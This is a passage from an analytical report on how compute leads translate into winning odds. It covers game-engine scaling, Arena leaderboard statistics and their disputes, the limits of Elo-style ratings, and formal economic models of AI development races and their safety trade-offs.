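| Go, since 1990 | Playing compute | 140 to 260, after conversion | 0.35 to 0.65 | 56% to 61% | Thompson and colleagues |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 | Playing compute | 209 | 0.52 | 59% | *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* |
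| Chess, Komodo Dragon 2.5 | Thinking time, 1 to 16 seconds | 149 | 0.37 | 56% | rebel13.nl |
| Chess, Stockfish 14 | Thinking time, 1 to 16 seconds | 95 | 0.24 | 54% | rebel13.nl |
| Chess, AlphaZero-style | Searches, 100 to 1,000 | 469 | 1.17 | 69% | Braun |
| Chess, AlphaZero-style | Searches, 1,000 to 10,000 | 189 | 0.47 | 58% | Braun |
| Chess, AlphaZero-style | Searches, 10,000 to 100,000 | 137 | 0.34 | 56% | Braun |

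Chess alone covers almost the whole range, from 0.24 to 1.17, so much of the difference between rows comes from how strong the programs already are.

### The ceiling at perfect play

Perfect play limits how strong a Connect Four program can get. Neumann and Gros found that the straight-line trend ended once their models came within about 10 Elo points of a program that solves the game, and they left the models beyond that point out of the fit.

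To add the ceiling to the ratio form, let C* be the compute needed for perfect play, and count any larger amount as C*. Suppose m is 1.25 and one side has ten times the other's compute. If both are below C*, the stronger side wins 95% of the time. If the weaker side has half of C*, the lead counts as only twofold, and the stronger side wins 70% of the time. If the weaker side has reached C*, the match is even.

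Harder games have a wider rating gap between random and perfect play. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On Jones's fitted curve for the 3×3 board, the gap is 240 points, so even a perfect player would score only about 80% against one who moves at random. Going from random to perfect play takes about three times as much compute on that board. On the 9×9 board, the gap is 1,860 points and the increase in compute is about 4,400 times. Jones's text says that the gap grows by 500 points per board size, but his fitted parameters give 270, which is the figure used here.

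### The ceiling made of draws

In chess, draws limit how often the stronger program wins long before it reaches perfect play, because strong players can hold a draw from a slightly worse position. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) describes AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Counting each draw as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64%, which is the expected score for a 100-point rating lead.

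Draws shrink the Elo gain from extra compute even when the stronger program still outplays the weaker one. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, the engine tester Adam Hair calls the falling gain per doubling an artefact of the draw rate and says the gain falls much less if you leave draws out. Braun's results fit this pattern, with draws making up 18% to 28% of games at 100 searches per move and 38% to 56% at 100,000.

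Expected score and the ratio of game pairs won to lost can differ widely for the same improvement. When the Stockfish developers announced version 17.1 in 2025, they reported a gain of up to 20 Elo points over the previous version, which is an expected score of up to 53%. They also reported that the new version wins nearly twice as many game pairs as it loses, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed. Both can be true if, for example, about 65% of pairs are tied, the new version wins 23% and loses 12%, and most decided pairs end 1½–½. Excluding ties, the new version wins about two-thirds of pairs.

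Uri Blass claims in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), another forum thread, that a doubling of speed was once worth about 70 Elo points and is now worth almost none for the top chess engines. He gives no data there, and even if he is right, Elo points describe expected scores. If the sides replay every draw until someone wins, the odds depend on the ratio of wins to losses, which can stay far from 1 while the expected score is near one half.

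### Why the chosen measure decides whether a lead lasts

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one on a small fixed budget. Better hardware and algorithms increase the effective compute of both, but the first developer's grows faster. They call a performance measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers' performance eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

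They prove that any measure with an upper bound is meek. An unbounded measure whose growth is regular enough is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Elo ratings in the games above grow faster than that, with the logarithm of compute, so they are mighty. Win rates against a fixed opponent are meek because they can't exceed 100%.

In this example, m is 0.6, about the value for historical chess programs, and two developers start evenly matched with a fixed opponent. The leader's compute grows tenfold each year and the follower's grows threefold.

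| Year | Leader's win rate against the fixed opponent | Follower's win rate against the fixed opponent | Leader's Elo lead over the follower | Leader's win rate against the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 66% | 125 | 67% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 96% | 627 | 97% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 1,255 | 99.9% |

Over the ten years, the gap against the fixed opponent shrinks from 14 percentage points to about a tenth of a point, while the leader goes from a modest favourite against the follower to a near-certain winner. All the columns come from the same compute figures.

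Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess against humans, where beating Kasparov once took a supercomputer and any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. Extra compute now adds almost nothing to a program's results against people, though it can still matter against another program. Whether a compute lead will last therefore depends first on whom the leader needs to beat.

They also say that Bradley–Terry strength could grow without limit in a game that has no draws. The Hex results show where this stops being true. The scale has no upper bound, but a finite game has a best possible way to play, which more compute can't improve on. In Jones's fit, even random play is a finite distance below it. If both developers reach perfect play, the leader's win rate against the follower falls back to 50%, however large its lead in compute.

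Fogelson and colleagues point out that when rewards are winner-take-all, as when a contract goes to whichever model performs best, a tiny lead may be enough to win every time, even on a measure where the gap is closing. This is the limit as m grows without bound. If luck affects which model comes out ahead, a closing gap moves the odds towards even. They suggest modelling that case with win rates or Elo ratings.

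### What you can borrow for other AI competitions

Games provide the best evidence that the ratio form can describe a contest in compute. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, equal ratios of compute give equal odds across most of the range between random and perfect play. Jones also looked for sudden jumps in performance as compute grew and found none. Performance may not grow as smoothly in a competition that depends on completing a long chain of steps, like the simulated cyberattacks.

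The values of m are harder to transfer. Each gives the odds for a single game, and the side with more compute is more likely to win a long match than a single game. At m = 0.6, a twofold lead in compute wins 60% of single games but about 98% of best-of-101 matches if the games are independent. Most of these tests also used the same software on both sides, whereas rivals usually have different software. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute as its opponent to make up for the difference in software.

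AlphaZero has another advantage over many AI systems because it produces its own training data by playing, and the rules determine who won. Extra compute may help less where data are scarce or success is hard to judge. Ratings also assume that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Jones warns that this assumption can fail, and where it does, no single curve relates compute to odds.

If you have no results from the competition you care about, a reasonable range to try for the exponent m is 0.25 to 1.25 per round. Over that range, a player with ten times the compute wins a single round 64% to 95% of the time if software quality is equal. To apply this to AI developers, you also need to estimate the gap in their software quality.

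## Read the odds between AI systems from leaderboards and matches

Two language models from different developers differ in compute, data and software. A rating built from direct comparisons captures the combined effect, so you don't need to estimate each part. The largest source of such ratings is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers.

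### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the names, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count. The paper that introduced the method, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), came with a dataset of 100,000 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models and 9.2 million votes.

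Chatbot Arena at first updated Elo ratings after every vote. It now fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, counts a tie as half a win for each side, and reports the results on the Elo scale. A single fit suits language models better than it suits chess players, because a released model doesn't improve with practice.

The fit also tries to remove influences that have nothing to do with quality. In simplified form, the equation is

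$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\frac{R_A-R_B}{174}+\gamma\,(x_A-x_B)$$

where R is a rating, x measures some feature of an answer's style, such as its length, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Arena estimates γ together with the ratings. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models in the same way, reports that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and that this "style control" has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

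Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more corrections for voter bias, both from May 2026. The site had started turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into battles between two models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to kinds of battle that appear more often, so that heavily used models don't dominate the fit.

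### What the gaps at the top are worth

The table converts the ratings of 22 November 2026 into expected vote shares, with a tie counted as half a vote for each model. The last column gives the number of direct votes between the two models needed to detect the difference at 5% significance and 80% power.

| Pairing | Ratings | Higher model's vote share | Votes for a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
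| 1st against 2nd (Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon) | 1,527 and 1,520 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 2nd against 10th (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 4.7) | 1,520 and 1,501 | 52.7% | 2,600 |
| 1st against 10th | 1,527 and 1,501 | 53.7% | 1,400 |
| 1st against 15th (Muse Spark 1.2) | 1,527 and 1,493 | 54.9% | 820 |
| 1st against DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,527 and 1,436 | 62.8% | 120 |
| 1st against Granite 4.1 8B | 1,527 and 1,305 | 78.2% | 22 |

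The top-ranked model would therefore lose about 46 votes in 100 to the tenth-ranked. On software prompts alone, Arena rated the first two models 1,549 and 1,548, which gives the first an expected 50.1% of votes. Because the ratings use style control, these are the expected shares when both answers have the same style. The shares in real battles can differ, since one model may write twice as much as the other.

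With n votes against roughly equal opponents, the standard error of a model's log-odds is about 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is 174 rating points, so the 95% interval for the model's rating is about ±680/√n points. This rule matches a French-language list in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), where the top model had 635 votes and an interval of ±27. The rule gives ±22 at 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), and ±10 at 5,000. For models with many votes, the reported intervals are a little wider, partly because the opponents' ratings are uncertain too. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* (2026) reports ±3 for a model with 103,000 votes, where the rule gives ±2.

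Gemini 4 Carbon was new to Arena in November, since Arena's changelog had no entry for it by 26 October. If it and Gemini 4 Argon had 5,000 votes each, the standard error of Carbon's 7-point lead would also be 7 points, and there would be about a one in six chance that Argon was actually better.

Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst rank each model could have, given the models' intervals. If every model had an interval of ±9, Gemini 4 Carbon's spread would be 1st to 4th, and the tenth model's would be 3rd to 15th or lower. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

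Counting one model as better only when the two rating intervals don't overlap is a cautious rule. In the sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source version of its rating code, OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1,079 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 1,067. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is 2.3 times its own standard error, which would normally count as a real difference.

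### What a vote measures

A vote records which of two answers a person preferred on a prompt they chose, and the voter may not be able to tell whether an answer is correct. Arena describes its text list as a ranking for everyday chat, and it can differ sharply from rankings of other skills. Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack, was seventh on that list in November. GPT-6 Astra, which solved the institute's harder range in every completed run, joined the list in September and was not in the top fifteen.

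The preferences are also those of a particular group of voters. *RSI Arena* estimated the effect of list items on votes at 0.29 in one stage of its study and 0.22 in the next, compared with the 0.03 Arena published in 2024. The intervals are wide (0.07 to 0.37 in the second stage), but the two groups of voters still seem to reward different things.

Some votes carry no information. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) tested how the ranks of three models changed with the percentage of arbitrary votes, and criticised Arena's filters for catching bots rather than careless people. Arbitrary votes act like a luck share and shrink rating gaps. If a fifth of voters tossed a coin, a true gap of 26 points would shrink to 21, and a gap of 222 to 169. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns looked statistically abnormal.

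A system's vote share is also a poor estimate of its chance of winning when many votes decide. A company that picks its supplier after one trial would choose Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemini 4 Argon 51% of the time, while one that follows the majority of 1,001 employees would choose Carbon about 74% of the time.

### The dispute over leaderboard practice

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data on 2 million battles and 243 models to argue that Arena's practices favoured large developers. They mainly objected that a few companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

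Every score is partly luck, so the best of many scores is probably a lucky one. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That's true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to choose between two identical models gets the higher score. With intervals of about ±21, the two scores will differ by 12 points on average.

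Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree mainly about how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on a spread between versions that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

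The rule for standard errors gives a rough check on LMArena's figure. If 50 versions are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes, the best score will be about 14 points too high on average, so luck alone could plausibly explain the figure. With 27 versions and only 1,000 votes each, the excess is about 22 points, which is most of the November gap between first and tenth place. The excess falls to about 7 points after 2,000 more votes on the chosen version. If the versions really differ, part of the gain is real, because the developer has found the one that voters like best.

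Singh and colleagues' figure for the share of data that went to open models is also closer to LMArena's than it seems. LMArena disputed a claim that open models got only 8.8% and gave its own figure of 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. They report another 29.7% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

Access to Arena data matters because developers can train on it. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. The versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts. The rise from the lowest to the highest win rate equals about 200 Elo points, while scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena replied that an AI judge, not people, decided these comparisons. Singh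 and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with human rankings on Arena, but training a model to do well on Arena prompts could weaken that correlation.

Neither side is neutral. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers.

When developers have tested a model before its release, Arena now marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If Arena lists a model before its official release, it now also requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Developers can still test several versions in private.

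It helps to check which version of a model was rated. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick in the *Arena-Rank* sample was six points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 161st, and the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released ranked 260th. Style control, which the sample leaves out, may explain part of the drop.

### Language models in game tournaments

In a game, the rules decide who wins, so voters' tastes don't matter. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, launched Game Arena, where general-purpose language models play one another. Eight models started with chess, using only text, without tools or software to check whether their moves were legal.

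OpenAI's o3 won the public event, which was a knockout. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes three rounds of at most four games each, with 2.5 points needed to advance. So few games give very little evidence of which model is stronger. A model with a 60% chance of winning every game, and no draws, would win a round about 65% of the time if a coin toss settled 2–2 ties, and would win the tournament only 27% of the time.

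The organisers based the official ranking on games between every pair of models instead. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches per pair, but after the event Chessdom quoted the organisers as saying there were more than 40. At 40 per pair, each model plays 280 games and its rating is uncertain by about ±41 points. At 100 per pair, the uncertainty would be about ±26. Either is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not models ranked next to each other.

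*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of two-player poker and Werewolf, a game in which a team tries to identify hidden opponents through conversation. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. This suggests that some ability carries over between games, but both models come from one developer, which also helps run the platform.

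A model that ranks first in two games may have better odds against its rivals in one than in the other. The chess list uses Elo ratings and the Werewolf list uses an "equilibrium rating", so a 100-point lead may imply different odds on each. To compare how widely the two games separate the models, you would have to convert both lists into expected scores for the same pairs of models, with an uncertainty interval for each score.

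Results from human players suggest how much the spread in skill could differ between games. A lead of one standard deviation gives a 73% chance of winning in chess and 53% in online poker. Detecting that lead takes about 35 games in chess and about 2,200 matches in poker, so a poker ranking needs far more play to be equally reliable. Language models may differ more from one another at poker than regular human players do, because some could make elementary mistakes, and that would reduce the number of matches needed.

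In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the same general rating gap gave very different success rates in different games.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If they all play one another equally often, each wins half of its games. The Bradley–Terry model then gives them equal ratings and predicts 50% for every match, although a forecaster who knew the head-to-head win rates would give the favorite 70%.

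The problem gets worse if the pool of opponents is lopsided. If we add four copies of C, all seven players meet one another equally often, and copies of C split their games, then B has the best record because it beats all five Cs, and A has the worst.

| Match | Real chance | Ratings from one C | Ratings from five Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 50% | 28% |
| B beats C | 70% | 50% | 62% |
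| C beats A | 70% | 50% | 62% |

B is now rated 164 points above A, although A beats B 70% of the time. Something similar could happen on a leaderboard that lists many versions of one developer's model. Giving less weight to common pairings wouldn't help, because each copy of C counts as a separate model.

Missing matches cause a different error. If A and C have never met, the ratings give A an 84% chance against C, but the real chance is 30%.

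A rating with more than one number can describe a cycle. One approach gives each player an ordinary strength θ and also a position (u, v) on a plane:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\theta_A-\theta_B+u_Av_B-v_Au_B$$

Giving A, B and C equal strengths and spacing them evenly around a circle with a radius of 0.99 produces the 70% cycle. The model needs three numbers per player instead of one, so estimating them takes more results.

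### How far real contests depart from a single scale

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on results from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, Renju (a relative of five-in-a-row) and the video games StarCraft and Hearthstone, and on votes from Chatbot Arena. For most of these, they estimated ratings from one part of the games, then fitted the model to the rest with the earlier ratings as additional terms. If the model were right, the extra terms would not improve the fit beyond chance, but they did in all eight datasets. The evidence was weakest for Chatbot Arena, where a correct model would produce a result this extreme about once in a thousand tries.

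Rejecting the model doesn't prove that cycles exist, because strengths that change over time or a curve with slightly the wrong shape could also produce a poor fit. Tang and colleagues point out that cycles are hard to test for directly, because most pairs of players never meet. With a very large set of results, a test can also reject the model over a departure too small to matter for a forecast.

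Each method also predicted every game from the games before it. The comparison used average log loss, which is 0.693 for always predicting 50% and lower for better forecasts.

| Results | Games per competitor | Elo | Four-part vector rating | Separate win rate for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 52 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
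| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo does clearly better than more flexible methods in tennis and StarCraft, although its assumptions fail there. Tang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. A more flexible method eventually describes the contest better, but it makes more mistakes while it learns, and 40 or 50 games per player are too few for it to catch up. In their simulations, the flexible methods did better once players had enough games.

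The card game Hearthstone is the exception among the real results. The data cover only 27 competitors with thousands of games each, and the vector rating improves on a coin toss by about two and a half times as much as Elo does. But all the forecasts there are close to useless.

For language models, the choice of method hardly mattered, so a single scale was good enough to predict votes on Chatbot Arena at that time. The site had 129 models, which make 8,256 pairs, and an average of about 180 votes per pair. The result doesn't cover contests with more room for counter-strategies, such as Werewolf or a cyberattack on a defended network. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the Bradley–Terry model a poor fit for about 200 chess programs.

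The order of Elo ratings can be unreliable. Depending on who plays whom, Elo can fail to give a consistent ranking even when there are no cycles.

A changing mix of tasks can also distort ratings. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with the mix shifting from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway changed the ranking of the other models, because the fit kept D's results on the old mix and had none on the new one. On Arena itself, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Arena says its weights keep scores unbiased however it samples the models, but weights can't replace votes that a retired model never received.

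### Checks before you trust a rating gap

1. Look at the opponents. Leave out one group of them, such as all the models from one developer, and fit the ratings again. If the gap moves by more than its interval, it depends on the pool. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play two AI-built games and vote for the better one, reports both a plain win share and the expected win rate against an average opponent. A large difference between the two means that a model met unusually strong or weak rivals.

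2. Find out which votes count. *RSI Arena* left out battles with web search and kept 795 of the 1,291 accepted votes from its first stage. Arena's filter for repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes. Check whether the gap survives without the filters, and whether any of the votes date from private testing.

3. Separate the ties. If 30% of votes are ties, a vote share of 53.7% means 38.7% wins and 31.3% losses, so the leader takes 55% of the decided votes. A change in how often people can call a tie stretches or shrinks the scale even if no model changes. Battles that start inside Arena's ordinary chats have no ties. *3D GameDev Arena* counts a vote that both games are bad as half a win for each.

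4. Test for cycles. Take three models that have all met and multiply the odds of A against B, B against C and C against A. If the single scale is right, the product should be close to 1. In the 70% example it is 12.7. With 500 votes per pair, luck alone keeps it between about 0.74 and 1.36 in 95% of cases. With 100 votes per pair, roughly Arena's average in November 2026, the range is 0.5 to 2, which would hide a mild cycle. Among thousands of such triangles, some will fall outside the range by chance.

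5. Calculate the interval of the gap, not of each rating. If two models have independent intervals of ±10, the interval of the gap is ±14. Then convert both ends into vote shares. A 26-point lead with ±14 means anything from 51.7% to 55.7%.

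## Judge a forecast of who wins an AI race

Formal models of AI races contain a contest function, so they show how much a forecast of the winner depends on decisiveness, which is how steeply the chance of winning rises with a lead. The papers that present these models give little or no evidence for the steepness they use.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a leading developer's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows fivefold a year, and a rival follows the same path four months behind. The leader then has 5^(4/12), or 1.71, times the rival's effective compute. In the ratio form, the leader's odds of winning are 1.71^m, so its chance of winning is 57% at m = 0.5, 63% at m = 1 and 94% at m = 5.

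| Growth of effective compute | Lead | Compute ratio | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 1 month | 1.14 | 52% | 53% | 66% |
| Fourfold a year | 4 months | 1.59 | 56% | 61% | 91% |
| Fivefold a year | 4 months | 1.71 | 57% | 63% | 94% |
| Tenfold a year | 4 months | 2.15 | 59% | 68% | 98% |
| Fivefold a year | 12 months | 5 | 69% | 83% | nearly 100% |

For a four-month lead, raising the growth rate from fourfold to tenfold a year adds 7 percentage points to the leader's win probability at m = 1, while raising m from 1 to 5 adds about 30.

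Fivefold growth and four months are round numbers for the example, and a forecaster should use current estimates instead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab's installed compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, before any gain from algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues cite the research organisation Epoch AI on the exponential growth of compute at leading developers. They add that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

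If compute grows by a steady percentage, each month of lead multiplies the compute ratio by the same factor. The ratio form in compute is therefore the difference form in months, with

$$k=\frac{m\,\ln g}{12}$$

where g is the growth factor per year. At fivefold growth, k is 0.134 × m per month. This lets you compare a model that measures leads in months with one that measures them in compute.

A compute ratio is only one way to measure a lead, and other measures can give a different answer for the same two developers. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research compute finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, so twice the research compute gives a lead of 4.1 months. If compute grows fourfold a year, a twofold compute ratio would look like a lead of six months. A comparison of chips also leaves out better algorithms that a developer keeps secret.

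### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman: the highest score wins

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, always wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains the subtraction by saying that precautions slow a team down.

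This contest function is the difference form with infinite k, so the higher score always wins. Armstrong and colleagues cite arguments that the first AI will be extremely powerful. Those arguments bear on the size of the prize, but the paper gives no evidence that luck has no effect on who gets there first.

In equilibrium, the most capable team wins in all three cases that Armstrong and colleagues study. The scoring rule alone doesn't guarantee this, since a team with c = 0.5 and s = 0.1 beats one with c = 0.8 and s = 0.6. If nobody knows any team's capability, all teams choose the same level of safety, so the team with the highest c has the highest score. If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more precautions, but not enough to lose their lead.

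The case in which everyone knows everything shows what happens to a small lead. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the top two teams. Let e be their enmity, so that a rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team that loses. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). These are equal when

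$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader chooses this level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader is certain to finish first, but its AI causes a disaster 90% of the time. A forecast that this team will "win" is therefore right about who finishes first but usually wrong about who benefits.

Armstrong and colleagues vary μ, which sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, but they don't vary the steepness. For two teams with e = 1 that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 67% at μ = 1 to 42% at μ = 2.

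Putting the two scores into the difference form adds luck to their model. For two equally capable teams with e = 1, the equilibrium level of safety is then 2/k. Both teams take every precaution at k = 2, run a 50% risk of disaster at k = 4 and a 90% risk at k = 20. As k grows without limit, safety falls to zero, as it does for a tie under the original rule.

Luck also affects who wins. At k = 20, a leader ahead by 0.1 would win 88% of the time if both teams were equally careful. In equilibrium, the leader gives up part of its lead by taking more precautions than its rival (s = 0.14 against 0.08), and wins only 65% of the time.

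### Roussel and colleagues: a curve with an uncertainty parameter

A softer contest function appears in a preprint of May 2026. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would gain by pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant mental work. Two states each choose to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which carries none. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

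$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is a parameter that they call technological uncertainty. This is the difference form with k = 1/σ. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the capability scale.

Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers but offer no data for σ. They draw their charts for σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, and say that as σ approaches zero, the smallest advantage guarantees a win. The table applies their formulas to those two values and a smaller one, for equally matched states when the winner takes everything. The last two columns give the smallest loss from catastrophe at which a state prefers to pause, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

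| σ | k | Chance with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of racing past an equal that pauses | Cost needed to pause if the rival pauses | Cost needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 62% | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 73% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 88% | 95% | 2.2 | 53 |

The case for pausing alone depends heavily on σ. Someone who believes a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win is good should pause at σ = 0.2 even if the rival races, but should race at σ = 0.1. A smaller prize strengthens the case for pausing, as a shallower curve does. If losing the race safely still gives a state 30% of the value of winning it, the 1.6 in the middle row falls to 0.8.

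Two features of the model make its conclusions weaker than they look. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, yet the two states' chances always add up to 100%, so one of them always wins. Doubt about feasibility would lower both chances, whereas σ only moves them towards each other. The model also assumes that the frontrunner still wins with probability P under a mutual pause, only more safely, which is why a state with a big lead finds a pause so attractive. At σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner prefers a mutual pause however small the cost of catastrophe, while the laggard prefers one only if that cost is at least 3.6.

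### Gan: odds that depend on months of head start

Gan's paper of November 2026 models three AI labs during a takeoff period. The period starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. If lab 1 finishes at date $T_1$ and lab 2 at date $T_2$, their odds of winning a commercial prize are

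$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{k(T_2-T_1)}$$

with k = 0.075 per month. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5. A four-month head start multiplies them by 1.35, which gives a 57% chance against one rival and 40% against two level rivals. At fivefold growth in compute, this k corresponds to m = 0.56.

Gan assumed that racing labs put 50% of their compute into research and solved for the k that would make 50% each lab's best choice, rather than estimating k from contest results. The resulting value also depends on several other assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and a prize equal to half the value at stake.

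Depending on those assumptions, the same research share is compatible with a year's lead raising a lab's chance of winning barely at all or a great deal. Gan points out that the labs' behaviour determines only the product of k and the prize's share of the total value. If the prize were a quarter of that value, k would have to be 0.15, and a one-year lead would mean odds of 6 to 1 in the leader's favour. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the published figures imply a k of only about 0.01, which would give a lab with a one-year lead a 53% chance of beating one rival.

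Gan also halves and doubles k while holding everything else fixed:

| k per month | Chance with a one-year lead over one rival | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 61% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| 0.075 | 71% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.15 | 86% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The labs race harder when a head start is worth more. The model reserves 5% of compute for safety research, so they can put at most 95% into racing. Once they reach that limit, a steeper contest has no further effect.

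Even when the curve is shallow, a lab that falls very far behind has little chance of winning. Suppose one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the share that would be best for all three labs together. Its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab would finish about 49 months after them, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%.

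Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that steepness has a similar effect when two firms share a prize instead of competing for all of it. Each firm's share follows the difference form, and the risk of disaster rises as the technology advances. They calculate the furthest that competition can push the technology before both firms stop. For one set of illustrative values, that limit is 1.0 when the shares do not depend on the technology, 3.5 at k = 1 and 4.7 at k = 2, where 1 is the progress a firm makes in one unit of time.

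### Research races

For a race to a discovery, the standard models of patent races give an m of 1 or less, and experiments with game-playing programs give 0.25 to 1.25. These values suggest that a four-month lead is a modest advantage, and each extra rival makes it smaller. At m = 1, a leader four months ahead of two rivals tied with each other wins 46% of the time.

More rivals may also change how fast everyone goes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

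AI that speeds up AI research could make a research race much steeper. Gan assumes that research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Capability in the model runs from 0 to 1, and the second half of that range takes only about the last 3 of the 18 months. A lab that follows the same path four months late starts when the leader is at 0.06, and is at 0.41 when the leader reaches 1. The lead is still four months, but the gap in capability has grown tenfold. The odds stay at 1.35 to 1 if the prize depends on dates, as Gan assumes, but the same four months could be decisive if the prize depends on the gap in capability when the leader finishes.

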